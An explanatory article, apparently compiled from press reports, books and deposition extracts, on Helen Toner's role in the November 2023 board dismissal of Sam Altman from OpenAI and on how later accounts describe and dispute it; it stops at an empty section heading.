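# How the 2025 books and court testimony describe Helen Toner's part in Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

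## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what had Toner said about it before 2025?

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, from 2021 to November 2023. She was one of the four directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and by the end of the month Toner was off the board. Two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI have since added a good deal to the public account of her part in the dismissal. She disputes some of what they added.

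According to the Wall Street Journal interview *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023), Toner worked as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants based on the principles of effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good). She then helped set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she was director of strategy. She took over her OpenAI board seat from Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy, whose wife had co-founded the rival company Anthropic.

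### Why a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) said that investors and employees could earn a limited return, at most 100 times the stake for the first round of investors, and that anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also controlled the subsidiary through its board, and every investor and employee signed agreements that the Charter, OpenAI's statement of its mission, came before their own financial interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

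Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no seat on the board. According to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023), the board had "complete, unchecked power to remove the CEO". In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, which makes directors more cautious about dismissing a popular chief executive. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, although press coverage indexed by the essayist Gwern reports a deal that valued the company at $80 billion.

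The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, did not, and these three were the independent directors. A majority sufficed for any decision, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out, so four people could remove the chief executive. The independent directors were one vote short without Sutskever. (The arrangement has changed since. Under the structure that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes, in force from October 2025, the nonprofit still controls the business, but investors now hold conventional shares.)

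### The sequence of events

- 16 November 2023 (Thursday): The four directors had made their decision by this date. Toner later said that they had discussed it intensively for several weeks and had told almost nobody except their lawyers.
- 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who quit the company the same day.
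- 18 and 19 November: Murati pressed for Altman's return, and the directors negotiated over it. They also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, which became a point of contention in Sutskever's testimony.
- 19 November (Sunday): The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who held the post until 21 November by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, DeepLearning.AI's guide to the shake-up. Toner announced the appointment to the staff on Slack, the company's messaging system.
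- 20 November: Microsoft said that it had hired Altman. Some 700 employees, by the count of the software developer Simon Willison, signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever later said that he regretted his own part, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- 21 November: The board agreed to rehire Altman. The deal gave seats to Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, and kept D'Angelo. A Fortune (2023) report of 22 November had Toner's own seat still under negotiation.
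- 29 November: Altman formally returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In the message to staff from Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman thanked both women for the "huge amount of effort" they had put into the settlement.
- 8 December: A committee consisting of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.
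- 8 March 2024: OpenAI announced the outcome, and Altman rejoined the board.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board, and found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's decision and its reasons. They also found that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors or customers. Taylor added on a call with reporters that the directors had "acted in good faith", as quoted in OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

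The summary was harsher about the board's procedure. It said the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. It also said that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase means only that nothing obliged the directors to dismiss Altman. It leaves open whether he had misled them, as does the rest of the summary. The summary can't be checked against a full report because OpenAI published none. In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, wrote that the inquiry had never produced a written report. The two men who commissioned the review had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

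### Toner's account, from December 2023 to May 2024

Toner first explained the decision in a short post on X as she stepped down. In the post, which Robison (2023) reproduced in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She was answering a theory, which had spread within days of the firing, that believers in AI doom had tried to slow down a successful company.

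The Wall Street Journal interview followed on 7 December. Toner told Bobrowsky that the issue was trust, not safety, and that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". Most of the new material concerned the days after the firing. She said that during the employees' revolt, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties (the legal duty to act for the body one serves) if the company fell apart, and tried to claim that it would be illegal for them not to resign at once. She saw this as an "intimidation tactic". She replied that the company's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission", which startled some of the executives in the room. That remark became the only thing many people knew about her.

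She told the Journal that she had meant something narrower. The mission was for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that outdoes people at most tasks), to benefit humanity, she said, and OpenAI's survival was not by definition necessary to that. OpenAI's own documents give her some support, since the company wrote in 2019 that the subsidiary's primary fiduciary obligation was to the Charter. She did not argue that a collapse in November 2023 would in fact have served the mission, and she said everyone had worked hard to keep the company going. The account of what the lawyer said, and in what tone, relies on her word.

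Toner said more six months later, after WilmerHale had finished its work. On 26 May 2024, she and McCauley published an article in The Economist arguing that AI firms must not govern themselves. They wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had increasingly constrained the board's ability to uphold the mission, as quoted in Capital Brief's *OpenAI's former Australian board member claims toxic culture of lying*. They also wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the directors that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They stood by the dismissal and concluded from it that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

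Two days later came the interview on The TED AI Show, a podcast, which Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called her fullest account to date. For years, Toner said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was going on at the company and "in some cases" lied outright. She gave four examples:

- Nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."
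- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not judge how well these worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

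Toner said that the press had exaggerated the paper's importance. The attempt to remove her came in late October 2023, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman, so by her account it confirmed a suspicion they already had. She gave more weight to a series of conversations, mostly that October, in which two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman and did not believe he would change. The executives spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. Altman could produce an innocent explanation for any single incident, she said, but after years of this none of the four directors could believe what he told them. They kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he found out.

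She also gave reasons for his return. She said employees were told that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back with a new board of his choosing, which she considered a false choice. Some also stood to make a lot of money from a coming share sale, she said, and others were afraid to speak because they had seen Altman retaliate against critics. Relying on press reports rather than on what she had witnessed, she said that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this, saying that Y Combinator had told Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and that Altman had agreed to leave. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, an analysis largely friendly to Toner, called the episode a grey area and noted that it was the only one of her claims that anyone had contradicted by then.

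### How OpenAI answered

Taylor replied for OpenAI in a statement that the podcast's host read out at the end of the episode. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", that WilmerHale had found that safety concerns did not drive the decision to remove Altman, and that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for his reinstatement. On 30 May, he and Summers also replied in The Economist. They wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Kachwala (2024) quoted that phrase for Reuters in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*.

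The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called this misdirection. His *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* argued that the old board had complained about Altman's candour, whereas Taylor and Summers had rebutted a complaint about safety. He is mostly right. A finding that safety did not cause the dismissal does not answer the charge of dishonesty, and Altman's openness with a new board in 2024 is poor evidence of how he treated the old one. But candour and safety were not as separate as Marcus suggested. One of Toner's four examples was about safety processes, and her Economist article had discussed the firing as part of an argument about safe AI. Taylor and Summers also made one point that bore on her credibility: she and McCauley had given WilmerHale "ample input", and the committee had still backed Altman after hearing the results.

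OpenAI's board members did reply in detail on one example, writing that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months (quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024). *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended Altman in the same way. It cited reporting in The Atlantic that people inside OpenAI thought of the launch as a "low-key research preview", and suggested that perhaps it did not then seem worth the board's time. Marcus objected that the earlier model was a tool for programmers, unlike a chatbot for the public. Neither defence contradicts the claim that the directors first read of the launch on Twitter. The complaint must be that nobody told the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever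 were also on the board and worked at the company. Mowshowitz conceded that this complaint is modest when taken alone, and it shows a failure to inform rather than a lie.

The Startup Fund is a more serious matter and is better documented. Gwern's index lists a 2024 headline about OpenAI removing Altman's ownership of the fund. This shows that Altman had owned it, but not what he had told the directors.

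### What she left unexplained

In December 2023 Toner declined to give the Journal specific reasons for the vote, to discuss her dealings with Altman, or to say whether she would have done anything differently. In May 2024 she still had examples that she "can't share". She did not identify the inaccurate statements about safety processes, quote any of the lies, name the two executives, or mention the 52-page memo against Altman that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors. She also did not explain why the board, which had such documents, gave employees only a sentence about candour while they were deciding whether to sign the letter.

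She also said little about her own part. Hetzner called her "one of the ringleaders", but nothing she had said in public confirmed that or ruled it out. Apart from her exchange with the lawyer and Altman's campaign to unseat her, her account is almost all in the first person plural. She said that "all four of us" reached the conclusion and that "we" talked it over. She did not say who first raised the idea of dismissing Altman, who approached the executives or was approached by them, or what she herself did in the weeks before 17 November.

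## How do "The Optimist" and "Empire of AI" describe Toner's role?

*The Optimist*, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, and *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, both came out on 20 May 2025. Both books separate what Toner did from what the other three directors did. Hagey had already published her account of the firing on 28 March, in a Journal excerpt titled *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. Hao, who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, gives hers over several chapters.

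Neither Hagey nor Hao presents Toner as the leader of a group alarmed by AI, and both were writing against an older account of the firing. An early New York Times reconstruction, which the Star-Advertiser carried as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, presented it as the outcome of years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw profit and prestige in it. Toner's background in effective altruism made it easy to cast her as the leader of the first group.

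### What Hagey shows Toner doing

Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. She also interviewed Altman, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*.

Toner traces her doubts to something Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022. He said that the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is probably what she had in mind in 2024 when she said, without giving an example, that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes.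 The episode shows that he told the directors something untrue about a matter of record, but not that he knew it was untrue.

Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about that either. In *OpenAI #12*, a point-by-point commentary on Hagey's article, Mowshowitz linked the test to Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and argued that it was not a trivial oversight. Both digests credit Toner with finding out about the approvals, but in the India episode they mention her only as one of the directors Altman did not inform.

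Soon after the directors learned who owned the Startup Fund, Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did. He would not say what was troubling him and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that Altman managed people by first saying whatever got them to do what he wanted, and that if this failed he would "undermine you or destroy your credibility" (Hagey, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*). Murati also complained that Brockman, who nominally reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised such issues with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share her criticisms with the board.

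Sutskever told Toner his own concerns only after this. He had a grievance too. By Hagey's account, Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. According to Al-Sibai's summary, Sutskever had waited years for a chance to persuade the board to dismiss Altman. So the two people who brought Toner the case against Altman had each fallen out with him, or with his deputy, over their own jobs. That was a reason to want evidence beyond their word, and the directors asked for it.

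### How the Sutskever memo came about

Sutskever later testified that the independent directors asked him to collect screenshots to support what he had been telling them, though he could not remember whether the request came from all three or from D'Angelo alone. He assembled dozens of examples of alleged lies and other misconduct. Mowshowitz, citing Hagey's article, reports that most of the screenshots came from Murati's Slack account.

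One of them concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman had told Murati that, according to OpenAI's legal department, Turbo did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with the company's head lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review was defensible but that misreporting a lawyer's advice was not. Unlike the complaints about Altman's manner, this one was supported by a written message and a witness.

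Sutskever and Murati sent the material to the directors as large PDF files in self-deleting emails. Hagey, as quoted by Transformer, says they took this precaution because Sutskever "was terrified" of how Altman might react if he learned of these contacts. The directors had also been wary, and told Sutskever they had worried that he might be a spy Altman had sent to test their loyalty.

It is less clear what Toner did with the documents beyond reading them. The digest *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says she joined Murati and Sutskever in recording Altman's conduct. Longer summaries of Hagey's article attribute that work only to the two executives, so the digest probably merged three people's roles into one sentence. A passage on Readwise, apparently from the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, adds that Toner and McCauley took the memos "as a confirmation of what they had already come to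 believe". If that is right, Toner had turned against Altman before she read the memos, and they gave her evidence to cite.

Hagey's reporting also helps explain why the board told OpenAI's staff so little, a question Toner had left open. Much of the evidence had come through Murati, whom the directors were counting on as interim chief executive, and they kept quiet largely to protect her. Mowshowitz, who thinks any responsible board would have fired Altman on these facts, points out that this doesn't explain why the directors did not tell Murati herself their reasons for firing him. She later joined other executives in threatening to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes.

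### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had written with two colleagues. The paper examined how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, and proposed "costly signals", meaning actions that would be damaging to take if the promise were insincere. One case study covered OpenAI and Anthropic. *Decoding Intentions* credited OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but said the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that account and set off a rush among competitors. It interpreted Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as a sign that the company wished to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

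Within days of the firing, the New York Times reported, based on an email it had obtained, that Altman had reprimanded Toner over the paper. The Daily Beast summarised that report in *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. Hao describes a telephone call in late October in which Altman complained to Toner, fairly mildly, that the passage could look bad while regulators were examining OpenAI. Toner sent the board a note explaining herself, and the matter seemed to be over.

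Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of the paper. Sutskever raised this with McCauley and found that she had said no such thing. According to Mowshowitz, Hagey's article treats this as the most egregious of Altman's lies, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was enough by itself to justify dismissing him.

The directors took it so seriously because, without Toner, the board would have had five members, three of whom were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. That week, Willison (2023) posted Gwern's version of the argument, which was that a temporary majority would have let Altman appoint one friendly director, then others, until he controlled the only body able to remove him. Gwern was reasoning from outside, and the scheme needed Sutskever's vote, which Altman did not know he had lost.

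Toner witnessed neither Altman's remark about McCauley, which Sutskever reported, nor McCauley's denial. SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI* gives a different version, in which Altman told another director that Sutskever wanted Toner out. This is almost certainly a mistake, because other summaries of both books name McCauley, and Sutskever could hardly have shown Altman's claim to be false by asking McCauley if the claim had been about Sutskever's own opinion.

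Whether the paper was a mistake is a separate question, and Sutskever gave his view on it under oath. A chief executive may fairly object when one of his directors praises a competitor in print, but that would not entitle him to invent another director's opinion.

### What Hao adds

Hao had more sources than Hagey but less help from OpenAI. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 reports in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) that she conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. She also used internal memos and Slack messages. Deck (2025) recounts in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that OpenAI invited her to interview staff at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation.

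The fullest scene-by-scene outline of *Empire of AI* is an unofficial one on Pedro Doria's wiki. It needs to be read with care. For instance, it mentions a breach of a "Microsoft Developer Sandbox", which appears to be a wrong guess at what "DSB", the initials of the Deployment Safety Board, stands for. But it gives a detailed order of events and places Toner in three chapters.

Toner first appears as one of three independent directors on a board that had shrunk to six by the autumn of 2023, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. For months, the six could not agree on new members with a background in safety. Altman had meanwhile tried to edge D'Angelo off the board, and the independent directors felt that they received important information late, incompletely or by accident.

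Then, in late September, Murati met Toner for coffee in Washington. They mostly discussed routine matters about models and money, but Murati remarked that Altman was pushing the company to release products so fast that something bad could happen. Toner noted the warning but did not yet see how much lay behind it. A call from Sutskever, who had never contacted her directly before, changed her mind. He spoke indirectly, saying that OpenAI was trickier than it looked and that if he were more explicit, she would understand why he was being careful.

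Murati was blunter the next time, telling Toner that Altman became manipulative under pressure and had worse ideas when Brockman backed him. She also advised Toner to keep the next board seat from going to an Altman ally. Toner asked about the allegations that Altman's sister had made against him, which his family denies. Murati had no direct knowledge of them. Toner replied that the board could not judge a family's history or govern Altman's personality, but it could act on structures, the flow of information and executives' powers.

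In Hao's account, Toner took the same approach with Sutskever. When he laid out his worries, she proposed gradual remedies short of removing Altman: clearer performance targets, slower reforms and more oversight. Sutskever, who was by then moving towards removal, argued against them. He expected Altman to meet any formal target without changing how he behaved, and he thought that even taking Brockman off the board would leave the main problem in place. The false claim about McCauley came to light during these conversations. After speaking to McCauley, Sutskever rang Toner back, and they agreed that the independent directors needed to talk.

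From then on Hao writes mostly about the three directors together. They met almost every day, and Sutskever stayed out of their main discussions so that they would not feel he was steering them. No single discovery decided the matter. Complaints came from both the product and safety sides of the company, which made them harder to explain as factional conflict, and the directors had grievances of their own. They also came to think that Murati mattered more than Altman to the daily running of OpenAI, so they underestimated the risk of dismissing him. They regarded the row over Toner's paper as a distraction and suspected that Altman had helped to put it in the press.

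### Toner's place in Hao's argument

Hao's argument about the crisis goes beyond Altman's dishonesty. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, saying the companies take other people's data, labour, land and water and justify it with talk of progress. This leads her to ask who gets to shape the technology. Her Atlantic adaptation of the book, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, describes the November crisis as "a power struggle among a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites", which does not present the directors as the public's representatives.

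Hao's tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons* (2025), explains why she shows so little sympathy. It does not mention Toner, but it describes the circles Toner came from, including Open Philanthropy, where she had worked, and Holden Karnofsky, whose board seat she took over. Hao calls the effective altruists' fervour "cultlike". She divides the AI world into "Doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "Boomers", who want to go faster, and writes that both were "preaching from the same bible" because each claimed the moral right to keep AI in its own hands. She adds that after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, more and more Doomers saw Altman "in the worst light possible".

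Hao's reporting on the autumn of 2023 gives little support for turning that last remark against Toner. Hao describes her as slow to become alarmed, asking for procedures, and hearing the most troubling accounts from Murati, whom Hao presents as a practical manager with no ideological cause. The label of Silicon Valley elite also fits Toner poorly, since she worked at a university in Washington and held no stake in the company. A weaker form of Hao's point still holds. Four people did decide in secret who should run OpenAI, and when they would not explain why, Microsoft and the employees reversed the decision.

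In 2024, the press revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Hao reports that some of the staff then began to wonder whether the old board had been right about Altman.

### Who started it?

Transformer's reviewer concluded from Hagey's book that Murati and Sutskever instigated the removal, rather than the independent directors, "as commonly assumed". Fortune (2025) similarly interpreted Hao's book as placing much of the responsibility on the same two executives, who then failed to win over their colleagues. Both readings are hard to reconcile with Hetzner's description of Toner as a ringleader.

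Hagey and Hao differ on the sequence. In Hagey's version, Sutskever telephones Toner first and sends her to Murati. In Hao's, Murati has already met Toner for coffee in Washington before Sutskever calls. Both versions could be right if Murati only dropped a hint over coffee and spoke seriously with Toner after Sutskever's advice. Hao does place Murati's franker conversation after Sutskever's first call. In both books, the executives approach Toner rather than being recruited by her.

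"Instigated" is still too strong a word for Murati, though it suits Sutskever better. By Hao's account, Murati wanted the board to be better informed and at first hoped to repair things. Mowshowitz recorded at the time that she strongly denied a 2024 New York Times report that she and Sutskever were major sources of the board's case. Toner was more than a recipient of information. Both executives chose her as the director to confide in, she kept the conversations going, and she had caught Altman in one false statement before either of them approached her.

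Transformer's reviewer also found that Hao corroborates "virtually everything" in Hagey's book. The agreement is weak evidence, because very few people took part in these conversations, and two reporters who talk to the same few people will tend to agree. There is no public confirmation that Toner spoke to either author. Mowshowitz guessed that Murati was a source for Hagey's article but said he had no inside knowledge. Toner is the only person present in all the private scenes in Hao's book, which show her with Murati, with Sutskever and with Altman, so some of the detail may well come from her or from someone she confided in. If so, the picture of a cautious Toner whom others pushed along is partly her own account.

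Reviewers said more about Altman and the books' merits than about Toner. Transformer preferred *The Optimist* as the tighter book, though it found it sometimes "too quick to give Altman the last word", and called Hao's reporting in *Empire of AI* exemplary but her polemics flimsy. Deck admired Hao's argument about empire but noted that she often leaves it in the background when she returns to the intrigue at OpenAI. By contrast, the legal scholar Tim Wu, in a New York Times review that Hendrix (2025) quotes in *Decolonizing the Future*, valued Hao's book as a corrective to technology journalism "that rarely leaves Silicon Valley". Al-Sibai was the most critical of the directors, remarking that they were not candid with their own staff even though they had dismissed Altman for lack of candour.

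Toner is not known to have replied to either book, whether on X, in her newsletter *Rising Tide* or in her 2025 and 2026 interviews. Her silence does not mean she agrees with them, and she has neither confirmed nor disputed publicly Hao's claim that Toner first proposed milder remedies.

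## What did Sutskever say about Toner under oath, and what did she dispute?

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Ilya Sutskever on video in San Francisco. When extracts from this deposition (sworn testimony given to lawyers before a trial) came out that autumn, Toner wrote on X that one passage was false.

Those extracts cover fewer than thirty pages of a transcript of more than 350, and OpenAI's side asked nearly all the questions in them about Toner. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on Altman and mentioned Toner only as one of the three independent directors. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asked where Toner lived, whether she came to board meetings in person, whether she had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and whether Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Eddy seemed to be portraying Toner as a distant, part-time director with friends at a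 competitor.

Sutskever testified that Toner and McCauley each attended in person "from time to time", and that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He said both women seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, though he found this hard to assess. He never said whether he considered them experts in AI safety, because his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected to the subject and Eddy moved on after the argument. This was late in a session limited to seven hours, and Eddy did not ask several obvious follow-up questions.

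Sutskever also still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left in 2024. On Agnolucci's instruction, he refused to say how much it was worth. He had received no legal bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying them, "because I don't know who else it would be". At the trial in May 2026, he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Musk's lawyers wanted the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, but she declined.

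Sutskever's stake in OpenAI is a reason to treat his testimony with caution, but it doesn't explain the testimony very well. In the same deposition, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and had thought termination was the right response, which must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. His memory is the bigger problem, because he was describing a few eventful weeks from two years earlier and often said that he did not remember.

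### What he confirmed, and how he knew it

Eddy read Sutskever two passages from Hagey's Wall Street Journal article. Sutskever said he did not know the article and had not spoken to Hagey. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when "the board dynamics" would allow the directors to replace Altman, by which he meant a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He corrected the other passage, in which Hagey wrote that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

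Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because it had not been feasible until several directors left. He therefore had the idea by about the autumn of 2022, long before his unusual telephone call to Toner. Reuters reported that he told the jury in 2026 he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", which fits poorly with Hao's account that Murati at first hoped to repair things. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the deposition, concluded that the firing was "overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort". The testimony supports him on where the idea came from. But the two executives could not dismiss anyone themselves, and the independent directors chose to pursue the matter and asked for evidence.

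In the deposition, Eddy took Sutskever through his memo and asked whom he had spoken to before writing it. Sutskever said he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misreported, or to Diane Yoon, who sat in on Murati's meetings with Altman. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati had told him about these episodes, and he "fully believed" her. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had learned no facts that changed his view. The memo suggested people for the directors to question, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had questioned them and did not recall discussing it with the other directors.

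Sutskever's memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. The independent directors received the memo months before Toner told a version of this story on a podcast, but it doesn't strengthen her claim because Sutskever's account was hearsay.

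### Toner's paper and her seat on the board

Sutskever remembered Toner's October 2023 paper mainly for its praise of Anthropic. He called it "a strange thing for her to do". When Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for an OpenAI director, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever, one of the three people who voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, therefore shared much of Altman's complaint about her.

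Sutskever also testified that he had discussed with Altman asking Toner to leave the board, and said that "at least at one point, I expressed support". In the books, Sutskever catches Altman in a lie about who wanted Toner gone. His testimony complicates that account because he had wanted her gone too, or had said so.

Eddy did not ask Sutskever when he said it or whether he meant it. Sutskever may have been annoyed by the paper and changed his mind once he saw how Toner's departure would affect the majority he had waited a year for. Or he may have agreed with Altman to avoid making him suspicious. Sutskever did not offer this second explanation, which is a guess, but he testified that he kept the memo from Altman because, had Altman known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

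Altman probably heard this support. If so, he had reason to count on Sutskever's vote against Toner, and the threat to her seat was more concrete than outsiders such as Gwern could have known in 2023. This does not justify what he said about McCauley, who confirmed in her own deposition that he had misrepresented her, according to the extracts in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

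In her reply on X, Toner objected to what Sutskever said about Anthropic. She did not address the paper or his support for removing her.

### Was the destruction of OpenAI "consistent with the mission"?

Eddy also asked about a remark that had been attributed to Toner since the week of the firing. Nobody disputes that she said something like it to OpenAI's executives, but accounts differ on how strong her claim was and what she was replying to.

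The press soon reported several versions of the remark. In one widely repeated wording, the company's destruction "could be" consistent with the mission. Futurism, retelling the New York Times report, wrote that Toner said destroying the company was more consistent with the mission than having Altman back, which turns a statement about what the mission allows into a preference. A 2023 commentary in Fortune attributed the remark to the whole board and added that "those board members saw it that way". Later, *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*, a press story about her Wall Street Journal interview, described Altman's removal, rather than the company's destruction, as consistent with the mission.

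Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it was consistent, "but I think she said it even more directly than that". By her own account, however, Toner was answering the lawyer who had warned the directors about their fiduciary duties.

These two accounts can both be true. Toner says executives were in the room when she answered the lawyer, so the lawyer and the executives may have pressed the same point at one meeting. If she was answering the lawyer, who said that a collapse would be illegal, she was rebutting a legal point. But executives who had just said that their company was about to be destroyed could easily have heard the same words as indifference.

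OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, supports Toner on the principle. It says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which comes close to answering the lawyer directly. It also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI, and it promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. By making those promises, OpenAI accepted that its mission could continue without it. But the Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, and that it expects to need substantial resources, so a director could not conclude from it that the company's survival was a minor matter.

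It is much harder to argue that a collapse in November 2023 would have served the mission. By Monday, Altman and most of the staff were likely to move to Microsoft and continue their work there, with no nonprofit board above them. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

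Toner's explanation in December 2023, that OpenAI's survival was not by definition necessary to the mission, is fully consistent with that answer. If that is all she meant, she and Sutskever agreed on the principle, and she has never publicly claimed that the extreme circumstances had arrived. They disagreed about what to do about the threat. In the deposition extracts published by Heath, Sutskever says he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", while Toner kept negotiating. Her remark was a fair reading of the Charter, but it was a poor reply to her listeners, who needed to hear that the board intended to keep the company running.

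### The Anthropic call

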